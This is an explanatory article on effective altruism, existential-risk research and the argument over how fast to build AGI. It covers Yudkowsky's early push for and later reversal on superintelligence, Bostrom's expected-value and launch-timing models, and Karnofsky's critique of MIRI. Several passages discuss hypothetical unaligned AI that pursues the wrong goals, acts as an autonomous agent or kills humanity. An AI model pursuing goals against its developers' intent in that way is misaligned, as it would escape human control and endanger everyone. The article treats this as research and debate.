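# Effective altruism, existential-risk research and the dispute over how fast to build AGI

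## Who the two communities are and where they overlap

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement, begun between about 2006 and 2011, whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for ways to do the most good with limited money and time. The existential-risk community consists of researchers, institutes and campaigners whose main aim is to prevent human extinction or any other event that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Many people belong to both. Since the mid-2010s, large parts of both have held that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, could be catastrophic if companies build it too quickly. People and money from both have also gone into the companies building it. The two groups came to this worry in different ways, and by December 2026 they were arguing, with each other and among themselves, over whether to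 slow, pause or stop the work.

### A question and an outcome

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *What is effective altruism?* defines the movement as using evidence and reason to work out how to "benefit others as much as possible", and then acting on the answer. The definition doesn't specify who the others are or what they need, but four principles in *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's introduction for newcomers, narrow it down a little. They are scope sensitivity (some actions do a hundred times more good than others, and this should guide which to choose), impartiality (nobody counts for less because they live far away or are unlike the giver), a "scout mindset" (trying to find out what is true instead of defending existing beliefs) and recognising that money spent on one thing is not available for another.

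Very different causes fit those principles. Effective altruists have paid for malaria nets, which save a child's life for about $5,500 on average, whereas the governments of rich countries typically spend over $1 million to save one. They have pressed companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. They have also funded work on pandemics and helped start the field of research on keeping advanced AI under control. The list could change. The Centre for Effective Altruism says in *Core EA principles* that it has more confidence in the principles than in most or all of the projects people pursue under them, and it acknowledges "substantial disagreements" inside the movement.

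Existential-risk researchers start instead with an outcome to avoid. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gave the field its best-known definition: a risk whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half covers a civilisation that collapses and never recovers, even if millions of people survive. A disaster that kills a tenth of humanity is not existential if the survivors can rebuild. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations' disaster-risk office, place such an event in the larger class of global catastrophic risks and note that researchers have not settled on any of the competing definitions.

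The test limits which outcomes count, but not what causes them, so researchers in the field study asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, engineered pathogens, extreme climate change and AI. Malaria doesn't meet the test, however many people it kills.

### How effective altruists choose between causes

Because effective altruists admit so many causes, they need a way to choose between them, an exercise they call cause prioritisation. The usual method asks three things about a problem. How much good would it do to solve it (scale)? How little money and labour goes to it already (neglectedness)? And how much of it would extra effort solve (tractability, or solvability)? 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines the three so that they multiply into the quantity a donor actually cares about:

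good done per extra dollar = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources per extra dollar)

Take two invented problems. The first costs the world 100 million years of healthy life every year, already attracts $10 billion a year, and would shrink by 1% if that sum doubled. Another $10 billion would then save 1 million healthy years, at $10,000 each. The second problem costs only 1 million healthy years, attracts $10 million, and would shrink by 10% if spending doubled. That is 100,000 healthy years for $10 million, or $100 each. The second problem is a hundred times smaller, and yet a dollar does a hundred times more good there. (80,000 Hours does the same sum with scores in which two points stand for a factor of ten, so that one can add instead of multiplying. On its scales these problems get 18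 and 22.)

The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs are hard to estimate. Solvability is a guess about the future, and a narrow, well-chosen problem such as malaria will score higher than a broad one such as global health, so a motivated person can raise a cause's score by defining it more narrowly. Scale involves the largest judgement. In 80,000 Hours' table, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1% scores the same as saving 100 million years of healthy life every year. 80,000 Hours calls such exchange rates extremely uncertain and warns that its yardsticks lag behind its current thinking. Someone who gives future generations less weight will rank causes differently, even with the same facts.

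Extinction became an EA cause mostly through longtermism combined with expected-value reasoning. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Reasoning by expected value means multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. The Centre for Effective Altruism prefers a 10% chance of saving 100 lives to the certainty of saving five, because the gamble saves ten on average. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of existential-risk research up to 2020, cites Carl Sagan's calculation that some 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity lasts another 10 million years on Earth. On that figure, lowering the probability of extinction by one in a million is worth 500 million lives in expectation, more than any bed-net programme could save. Many longtermists take this result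 as a reason to fund work against extinction. Beard and Torres point out that one can also take it as a sign that something is wrong with the reasoning.

### How existential-risk researchers choose, and who belongs

People whose first aim is to reduce existential risk have already chosen their cause. Bostrom's rule of thumb, which he named "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster. Their remaining task is to find the routes to disaster and block them. Early researchers studied hazards one at a time. They would trace a chain from nuclear war to firestorms, soot in the stratosphere and finally famine, then look for a link to break. More recently, some researchers have studied how exposed and vulnerable societies are, reasoning that a real collapse would probably have several causes that made one another worse.

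Membership is loose in both communities. By EA's own account, anyone who applies its principles to find better ways of helping is taking part, whatever they give and whichever issue they choose. *Effective altruism in depth* puts the number of participants at tens of thousands, in more than 70 countries. The existential-risk field has no shared set of principles, and people join it by working on the subject. Its predecessors include the physicists who campaigned against nuclear weapons in the 1940s and 1950s, half a century before anyone called themselves an effective altruist. The field's size is hard to measure because few institutions use the term and much of the writing circulates in online forums and shared documents. Sundaram and Mani found only 455 documents on existential risk in the Scopus database of academic literature up to 2024, and they knew of no institution in Asia or Africa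 explicitly devoted to the subject.

### AI and the rationalists

The two communities overlap most often in their work on AI, and they share a vocabulary for it. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers or humanity intend. *Effective altruism in depth* describes the fear that, if alignment fails, people would have as little control over their future as chimpanzees have over theirs. P(doom) is a person's subjective estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Two people who quote the same number may have different dates or different catastrophes in mind.

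Effective altruists often came to alignment through the three-part test. According to Beard and Torres, many longtermists picked AI because so few people worked on it, compared with nuclear security or climate change, and because more work seemed likely to help, rather than because they thought it the most likely cause of a global catastrophe.

Much of the AI branch of the existential-risk community came from the rationalist community, a movement around the website LessWrong whose members study probability and cognitive bias to form truer beliefs and act on them more effectively. Its central figure, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded an institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years he had concluded that such an AI would not share human values by default, and the institute, now known as MIRI, turned most of its research to that problem. From 2006 he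 wrote a long series of posts on reasoning, morality and AI. Some appeared on *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog connected with Bostrom's institute at Oxford, and LessWrong grew out of that blog.

The rationalists fall somewhere between the other two groups. They share EA's preference for explicit calculation and the existential-risk community's preoccupation with superintelligence. But a person can want to think clearly without wanting to give away a tenth of their income, and some rationalists reject the EA label. Some effective altruists also reject the rationalist label.

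Five organisations did much to shape what followed:

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, was the first organisation to work on aligning superintelligence as a technical problem, and now calls for a stop to AI development until someone has solved it.
- The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, helped to make existential risk an academic subject and closed on 16 April 2024.
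- The Centre for Effective Altruism promotes EA's principles and builds its community. Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?* dates both the centre and the name "effective altruism" to 2012, though other accounts put the name in 2011.
- 80,000 Hours advises people on how to do good with their careers.
- Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving (2025) on 18 November 2025, is a grantmaker that has helped its main donors, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, to give away over $4 billion.

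### How far they overlap

The same people often appear in both communities. The philosopher Toby Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, a group for people who donate a sizeable share of their income, and worked at FHI, where he wrote *The Precipice* (2020), a popular book on existential risk. Sandberg (2024) describes "substantial cross-pollination" in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's history that he admits is not unbiased. Effective altruists took the idea of existential risk partly from FHI, and FHI's researchers learned from EA to choose topics by asking what difference their own work would make.

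Funding also connected the two communities. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective charities in global health, and Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation (GiveWell, 2017). It later became FHI's most important funder, with grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. By July 2022 it had also given MIRI more than $14.7 million, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

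Nobody seems to have measured how many people belong to both communities. Beard and Torres, two well-placed observers, had the impression that in 2020 a large portion of existential-risk scholars, "maybe a significant majority", were effective altruists with longtermist convictions.

Any line between the communities is therefore approximate, but some people are clearly on one side of it. An effective altruist who donates to malaria charities needs no opinion about superintelligence, and some existential-risk researchers reject EA's ethics. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticize a "Techno-Utopian Approach" that they say dominates their field. They argue that researchers who take this approach define existential risk by the loss of enormous future value instead of by human extinction, and so build in utilitarian and longtermist assumptions that most people do not hold.

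Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and researcher whose work Beard and Torres discuss, holds that extinction is bad because of the harm to the people who live through it, and she does not count the trillions of future lives that would be lost. Her reasoning is close to what philosophers call a person-affecting view, on which outcomes matter only through their effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. If the suffering of the living is what counts, extinction is no longer vastly worse than lesser catastrophes, and slow problems such as soil erosion and freshwater scarcity deserve far more attention than the field has given them.

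Some critics think these distinctions matter much less than the participants believe. In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, the co-author of the history cited above, proposed the acronym TESCREAL, for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that the seven form one overlapping bundle with shared founders and roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and that its adherents use the prospect of extinction or utopia to justify building unsafe AI while drawing attention away from present harms such as algorithmic bias. They are right about some of the ancestry, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky both came out of transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology. Ozy Brennan, writing in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to EA, answered that the label treats quite different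 philosophies as if they were one. Brennan has the stronger argument on the speed of AI development, at least, because the acronym covers both MIRI, which wants the work stopped, and enthusiasts who want it to go faster.

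## 1996 to 2003: weighing the cost of delay against the risk of extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later did more than almost anyone to spread the fear of unaligned AI, at first tried to bring about superintelligence as quickly as he could. In *Sites* (1996), a mailing-list message he sent at seventeen, he announced an essay about the Singularity, by which he meant the creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence. The essay's "Interim Meaning Of Life" was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

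He thought there was little to lose, because a superintelligence would presumably discover any moral truths that exist and act on them, and if none exist, a world in which an AI has killed everyone is no worse than the present one. The weak step is the assumption that it would act on them, since a machine might understand what people value without being motivated to act on it.

Yudkowsky's first plan, set out in *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), was to build a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but redesign itself repeatedly, each time using its improved mind, until it passed human ability. He wanted it finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he considered nanotechnology the invention most likely to wipe out humanity. He hoped to have a superintelligence in place before anyone could use nanotechnology to fight a war.

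The plan called for volunteer programmers, an AI industry that would fund itself by making software cheaper to write, and a non-profit institute to coordinate the work. Yudkowsky expected opposition, and wrote that supporters should resist attempts to regulate AI or find ways around them, and that the project might have to move to Australia or, if necessary, China. The Singularity Institute, now MIRI, was founded in July 2000 and soon replaced the volunteers with a small private team.

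### Yudkowsky's reversal

He changed his mind in two steps. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) he considered whether an AI would be benevolent and described design features intended to make it so, but he still meant to press on. Then in late 2002, according to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he saw that the AI he had proposed in 1997 would have been fatal, insofar as its design was coherent at all.

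He thought that very few of the minds someone might build would leave people alive, so a builder who didn't know how to make one of those few should expect to fail. When other researchers told him he couldn't be sure their designs would fail, he compared this to asking how he could be so sure they wouldn't win the lottery. He also blamed his own temperament, because he had admitted that failure was possible without ever quite believing it. He concluded that he should go no further until he positively knew it was safe.

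That was a rule for Yudkowsky's own project. He still intended to build an AGI once he knew how, and the essay does not call for a worldwide halt. He wrote it six years after the event and describes his change of mind more fully than he defends it.

Yudkowsky addressed the objection that if careful people slow down, careless people will get there first, which has come up in nearly every argument about pausing since. He had once made the same argument. He now suspected that researchers who made it could vividly imagine losing to a rival but not killing six billion people by mistake. In his view, even the best of the available projects could cause that disaster if it fell short of what safety required.

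In the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, argued the other side. He expected that making an AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful one, so anyone who insisted on finishing the safety work first would probably lose the race. He also doubted that anyone could solve the safety problem without a concrete design to work on. Another reader replied that there is no point in building AGI sooner unless the plan leads to a good outcome. Both were right, but about different questions. Legg was addressing who would build the first AGI, and the other reader was addressing whether that matters if none of the candidates knows how to do it safely.

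### Choosing the order of inventions

While Yudkowsky was reconsidering, Nick Bostrom was studying dangerous technologies in general. His 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, the source of the field's best-known definition, also proposed a way to deal with such risks. Bostrom doubted that governments could stop a technology with large commercial value from being developed somewhere. An imperfect ban might be enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because a few violations do only a little harm, but not for a self-replicating weapon, because a single violation could kill everyone.

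But governments and funders can still influence which inventions come first. Bostrom used the term differential technological development for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others. In biology, that means pushing ahead with vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while holding back work on weapons. In nanotechnology, it means having defences ready before many states or groups can attack.

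The principle doesn't settle whether progress as a whole is good or bad, so someone who follows it can favour developing vaccines faster and pathogens more slowly. It is harder to apply to AI because the same system might be both the worst danger and the best defence, as Yudkowsky had thought when he wanted AI to arrive before nanotechnology. The principle still implies that the value of slowing AI down depends on what happens in the meantime. Five extra years would help a good deal if alignment research continued, but not much if it stopped along with everything else.

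### Lives lost per second

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) first made the case for haste as strong as possible. He argued that stars are burning with nobody there to use their energy, and that each year humanity delays settling space, people who could have lived there never do. He then estimated how many lives the delay prevents.

The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If an advanced civilisation could get 10⁴² computing operations per second out of each star, and simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷, it could run 10²⁵ minds per star, or 10³⁸ in all. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay forgoes some 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ every second. If only biological humans are counted, with ten billion around each star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would forgo more than ten trillion lives.

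Counting these as losses requires accepting that the lives would be worth living, that more good lives are better, and that a life matters no less because it comes later or because many other people exist. Bostrom shows that the last two conditions can be loosened considerably. If the conditions hold, bringing settlement forward by one second seems to do more good than any charity on Earth.

He then turned the argument round. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas nothing anyone does now is likely to shift the date of settlement by more than decades. The value of the future is roughly

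value = (chance of getting there) × (time available − delay)

and if the time available is a billion years, 1% of it is 10 million years. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth at least as much as a delay of 10 million years. Galaxies last longer than a billion years, so Bostrom wrote "over 10 million". Next to that, a delay of ten or fifty years is a rounding error. A utilitarian who cares about the total amount of happiness should choose safety whenever safety and speed conflict, and Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk should be priorities one to four.

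The title "Astronomical Waste" is a little misleading because the paper treats the waste from delay as a lesser worry than extinction. According to the EA Forum's entry *astronomical waste*, writers who use the phrase to argue for longtermism now usually mean the loss from never settling space at all.

### Thorstad's objection

Bostrom's figure of ten million years depends on humanity having roughly a billion years ahead of it. In *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that such calculations overstate the value of reducing existential risk. Two of his three points apply directly to Bostrom's.

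To have even a 1% chance of surviving for a billion years, or ten million centuries, humanity must keep its average extinction risk below about one in two million per century. When Bostrom writes of cutting risk by one percentage point, he means the total risk over that whole period. Cutting the present century's risk by one point would achieve much less, since later generations will face dangers of their own.

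Thorstad's other point is that those background dangers shorten the future one can expect. If the risk of extinction stays at 1% per century, humanity can expect to last about 100 centuries. One point of risk is then worth 1% of 10,000 years, which is 100 years of delay instead of 10 million. At 20% per century, it is worth about five. This leads to an odd result. The more dangerous someone thinks the world will remain, the less they gain by getting humanity through the current century. (The third mistake Thorstad identifies is to assume that future populations will grow until they fill the space available, although birth rates have been falling.)

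Longtermists usually answer that the present is unusually dangerous and that the risk will later fall to almost nothing, perhaps because people will have spread to many planets or because an aligned superintelligence will protect them. If so, humanity can still expect a long future, and Bostrom's figure stands. Thorstad replies that the risk would have to fall extremely low and stay there, and that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect this. Spreading to other planets would protect against asteroids, but it would not obviously help much against a hostile superintelligence.

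The objection weakens the claim that existential risk outranks every other cause more than it weakens the claim that safety outranks speed. Even at 1% per century, a one-percentage-point cut in risk is worth a century's delay, and almost nobody who wants to slow AI down is asking for a delay that long.

### If only living people count

All of this assumes that it matters whether future people come into existence. On a person-affecting view it doesn't, or not in the same way, and Bostrom noted in 2003 that this would change the conclusion. In an extinction, each of the six billion people then alive would lose about 40 years of life. That would be a terrible disaster, but of roughly the same order as poverty or disease. If people already alive had even a 1% chance of living to enjoy the new technology, they would also have a strong interest in its coming soon. A person-affecting utilitarian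 would have to weigh the risk of dying in a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age while waiting.

The weighing takes only a few lines. About 170,000 people die every day, which makes 62 million a year, or a little over 0.7% of everyone alive. Suppose that a successful AGI would put an end to nearly all of those deaths, and that an unsuccessful one would kill everybody. Let p be the risk of failure if the launch happens now, d the share of people who die in a year, and c the amount by which a year of safety work would cut the risk. A living person chosen at random survives with probability

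launch now: 1 − p

launch in a year: (1 − d) × (1 − p + c)

Waiting is better if c is larger than about d × (1 − p). If the risk is 5%, a year's delay has to cut it by roughly 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile. At 20% the delay has to cut the risk by roughly 0.6 points, and at 50% by just under 0.4, because half of the people who died during the delay would have died in the launch anyway.

Waiting is easy to justify if safety research is going well. If the risk of extinction starts at 20% and each year of research removes a tenth of what remains, the first year of waiting lowers the risk by two percentage points, when 0.6 would be enough to justify the delay. Waiting remains worthwhile for about ten years, until the risk is down to 7%. If a year of research removes only a hundredth of the risk, the first year lowers it by 0.2 points, and a person who cares only about people now alive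 should launch at once.

The calculation omits several things, including everyone not yet born. It also assumes that AGI would end death almost immediately, although a cure would still have to reach eight billion people after it was discovered. If AGI prevented only half of all deaths, the break-even cut would be about half as large. The calculation also counts all deaths equally, even though most people who die in a given year are old and a catastrophe would also kill children. This age difference matters little if success would give everyone a thousand more years, because the old and the young would then lose about the same amount, but it matters a lot if success would give them only twenty.

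The calculation leaves out other factors that favour building AGI sooner. A war or an engineered pandemic could happen during the delay, and a good AGI might make life better as well as longer. The calculation also assumes that a delay would make AI safer, which depends on who stops and what they do with the time.

### Bostrom's 2026 model

Bostrom returned to the question 23 years later in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), a working paper that considers only people who already exist. In his best-known book, *Superintelligence* (2014), he had put the interests of future generations first. The paper compares building AGI to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to playing Russian roulette with the whole species, as opponents of AGI often do.

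His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average living person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk of extinction below 97%. If the gain were only 20 years, the threshold would fall to 33%.

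Few people face that choice, though, so he goes on to ask how long to wait. People die at a constant rate m₀ before the launch (1/40, or 2.5% a year) and at a lower rate m₁ after a successful one (1/1,400). The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and shrinks at a steady rate r as safety research proceeds. The expected years of life from a launch at time t are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) × 1/m₁

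The first term is the life people get before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the slope to zero gives the best date:

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

When the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best date is today. These are some of the waits that Bostrom reports:

| Risk removed per year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
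|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The 31.4 corrects Bostrom's printed figure of 14.3. A reader who rebuilt the model found the error.) Waits are long when the initial risk is high and progress is slow but real. If progress is fast, the work is soon done, and if there is hardly any progress, waiting has no benefit.

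The entry for 20% risk and 10% progress is eight months, whereas the simple headcount gave ten years. Nearly all of the difference comes from the death rate. The model uses a constant 2.5% a year, which fits an average of 40 years left to live but is more than three times the share of people who die in a year, because real death rates are low in youth and climb with age. The model therefore overstates the loss from a short delay. With 0.75% in the same formula, the result rises from eight months to more than eleven years. The true answer is somewhat lower, since the people now alive would age as they waited, but it is still several years.

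Other assumptions matter just as much. If the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch immediately. If people discount future years at 3% a year, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If life after AGI is also twice as good as life now, it is again best to launch immediately. With a modest aversion to gambling one's remaining years, the best wait is 4.4 years, and the launch then has a 48% chance of killing everyone. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the particular numbers, and the variation in these results is a good reason to follow that advice.

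Bostrom puts more weight on a later version, in which the pace of safety research changes. Researchers have to guess what AGI will be like until it exists. Once they can study it directly, and even get it to help, he expects a burst of progress that soon tails off. In one scenario AGI is five years away, the starting risk is 20%, and safety improves by 5% a year until AGI arrives. It then improves at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, and slowly after that. A planner who controlled the whole schedule would build AGI at once, then pause for 1.3 years before deploying it. Bostrom's motto for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He chose the rates as illustrations, and the advice to hurry depends on whether the burst of progress happens and whether someone can stop at the right moment.

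He also argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait, and that a policy that gives priority to the worst off would move faster still. An anti-ageing treatment that arrived before AGI, however, would reduce the harm of waiting and could justify a much longer pause. He warns that a pause might come too early, drive the work into military programmes or less careful countries, or become a permanent ban. He says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

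### Replies to the 2026 paper

Some readers took the paper as a case for acceleration. The Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) summarised it in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, read it the same way, but he finds acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he reaches 65.

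Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong and answered some of his critics there. Jan Kulveit objected that the paper measures people's interests only in years of good-quality life, although living people also want their children to flourish and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that they do. He said that he did not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it was worth finding out what one part of a more complicated ethics would recommend. In reply to the point about children, he said that people also love their parents, who have less time to wait.

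Another reader called the outlook sociopathic and argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have staked everything on slim chances of immortality, and probably nobody would be here now. The reader also complained that the paper states the surgery comparison flatly, without a reminder that it holds only if future people don't count. This complaint is only partly fair, because although the sentence has no such reminder, its paragraph opens by saying that the paper takes a person-affecting perspective. Another weakness of the comparison is that a surgical patient risks only their own life.

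One critic cited a footnote where Bostrom says that the risk of doom can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a 97% chance that everyone dies is no worse than killing 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, yet anyone who cares even slightly about the future should prefer it because some people survive. Bostrom replied that the simple model was meant to show only the effect on life expectancy, not what is acceptable. He added that actively killing people may be wrong in a way that letting technology advance is not.

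Several readers thought Bostrom had left out options and outcomes. Some asked about cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later, and ordinary research on ageing. He agreed that progress in either would lengthen the best timeline, but thought few people would sign up for freezing and that longevity medicine had progressed slowly. Others pointed out that the model includes no outcome worse than death. If a handful of people controlled a superintelligence, they could keep everyone else in permanent servitude, and a longer life would then be no benefit.

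In the most useful reply, the reader who had found the slip in the table reran the model for people who would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. At 20% risk and 10% progress, they would accept 1,008 expected years of life instead of 1,120. The best wait then rises from eight months to eleven years, and launching immediately is no longer best in any case in the table. If people would give up half their life expectancy, the best wait is at least 28 years in every case.

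## 2006 to 2014: effective altruism begins with proven charities and doubts the case for AI

Effective altruism grew out of an argument about poverty. In 1972 the Australian philosopher Peter Singer asked readers to imagine walking past a child drowning in a shallow pond. Nearly everyone agrees they should wade in, even if it ruins their clothes. Singer argued that anyone who can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance ought to do so, and that it makes no difference whether the child is in the next street or on another continent.

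People who accept the argument still have to decide where to give. In 2006, Holden Karnofsky, Elie Hassenfeld and some of their colleagues at a hedge fund began comparing charities. Karnofsky and Hassenfeld founded GiveWell the following year. The philosophers Toby Ord and Will Crouch (now William MacAskill) launched Giving What We Can in Oxford in 2009, with a pledge to donate at least a tenth of one's income. In 2011, Crouch and Benjamin Todd started 80,000 Hours, named after the approximate number of working hours in a career.

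Singer's principle isn't limited to people alive today. But GiveWell wanted charities with proven results. Researchers can test whether bed nets work by comparing deaths in villages with and without them. Human extinction has never happened, so a charity's record can't show whether its work helps prevent it.

### Why GiveWell distrusted rough estimates

An early dispute over evidence was about deworming. In 2010 Crouch recommended a charity called Deworm the World, using a published estimate that deworming provided a year of healthy life for $3.40. The charity spent about 74% of its money on deworming programmes. Crouch reasoned that even if it wasted the rest, the cost would rise only to $4.60, which was still excellent, so donors didn't need to investigate further.

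Karnofsky thought this took a shaky number far too seriously. He gave his reasons in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). If donors simply pick the highest estimate, they have no reason to prefer a careful figure to a wild guess, and charities have no reason to publish details that might lower their score. (Shortly afterwards GiveWell found major problems in the published estimates on which Crouch had relied.)

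His remedy was to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what one would expect before seeing the estimate. A website that ranks beers does this by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, 3.66 out of 5. If a beer has v real reviews that average R, its score is

score = [v / (v + 10)] × R + [10 / (v + 10)] × 3.66

Under the same formula, a restaurant with three five-star reviews scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70. Most diners would agree with that ranking, although the first restaurant has the higher average.

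Charities don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky used the likely size of the error instead. Dario Amodei, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic ten years later, worked out the mathematics. If the prior and the error both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the adjusted value is an average of the prior and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. When the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, this simplifies to

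adjusted value = estimate / (1 + s²)

where s is the standard deviation of the error. An estimate of 10 then shrinks as follows:

| Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.1 |

Karnofsky used the formula against an argument he often heard from people who wanted him to support work on preventing extinction. They said that saving humanity is so valuable that any imaginable chance of success would justify a donation. He compared this to "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm an unimaginable number of people if refused. Suppose someone estimates that an action is worth a million units. A donor who thinks this estimate is 99.99% likely to be nonsense might still value the action at 100 units and feel cautious. But if the error is as large as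 the estimate, the formula gives a value of about a millionth of a unit, and a larger estimate would lower the value further.

Ord agreed that estimates need adjusting and said that Giving What We Can already adjusted them informally, but he objected to the bell curve. With Karnofsky's prior, the chance that any action is worth more than ten units is about one in 10²³, so the formula almost rules out extraordinary opportunities. The result also depends on the error in an estimate growing as fast as the claimed value. Karnofsky trusted his intuitions more than the formula and said that he would keep his objection even if the formula proved flawed. His argument is a good reason to distrust a vast number that rests on a guess, but it can't show that the risk from AI is small.

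Amodei was sceptical as well. In the comments he wrote that the existential risks he then took seriously were mainly asteroid impacts and nuclear war, and that he never expected to face a real choice between an existential-risk charity and a poverty charity.

### Karnofsky's critique of the Singularity Institute

Karnofsky had known about the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, since 2007. He wrote for GiveWell (2010) that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject, but he did not think the Institute was a good place to donate. GiveWell then set up GiveWell Labs, a programme that could consider any cause, and GiveWell's readers kept asking about the Institute. Karnofsky published his answer, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, on LessWrong in May 2012.

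The Institute hoped to develop a theory for giving an AGI "Friendly" goals, meaning ones in harmony with what people want. Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that it had succeeded as far as anyone could tell, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the proof. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if someone switched the machine on. The programmers might have written down the wrong goal, the right goal might have unforeseen consequences, or the machine might have a faulty picture of the world. Cryptographers had been proving systems secure for decades and still made such mistakes. In his experience, complex plans usually fail unless people can try them, see what happens and adjust.

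Karnofsky also thought the Institute had neglected a safer design, which he called a tool. A tool calculates the best option and displays it, as Google Maps does with routes, and the user decides whether to follow it. An agent makes the same calculation but then carries out the best action itself. He had argued for the distinction in a long exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the Institute, and they published the transcript (Tallinn and Karnofsky 2011). Since practically all software could run as a tool, he expected AGI to do so too, and people could then use it to work out how to build a safe agent. He thought the Institute was encouraging the more dangerous approach by concentrating on agents.

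Some people had told him that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that anyone that reckless would also ignore a theory of Friendliness, because using it would slow them down, and that security measures to stop such people would be more useful.

He also argued that the Institute's theory depended on a very specific future, in which AI jumps suddenly from narrow skills to overwhelming general intelligence. If progress were more gradual, he thought, earlier systems would change the world and the field so much that theories written in 2012 would be useless. He compared the work to designing Facebook before the internet existed. He put the chance at more than 90% that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant, unimportant or meaningless.

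In the rest of the essay, Karnofsky complained that the Institute had few impressive endorsements, published little and avoided tests of its own competence. Its supporters seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but he saw no achievements to back this up. The Institute had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money in a fund for later use, and said GiveWell would keep investigating that cause.

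He again rejected the argument that the Institute deserved money even if it had only a tiny chance of being right. He acknowledged that its leading figures rejected it too. Yudkowsky had coined the term "Pascal's mugging" for this kind of argument, and the Institute held that the probability of catastrophe was not tiny.

### The Institute's replies

Luke Muehlhauser, who had become the Institute's executive director in November 2011, conceded much of the criticism of its management. In a comment under Karnofsky's essay, he wrote that two months before his appointment the Institute had lacked a strategic plan, a working donor database, proper bookkeeping and regular checks on its bank accounts. Most of the remedies were in a beginner's guide to running a non-profit. When he telephoned the Institute's advisers, most said that nobody there had asked them for advice before. He wrote that the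 obstacle had been less a lack of money than "a gap in general rationality", even though the Institute taught rationality.

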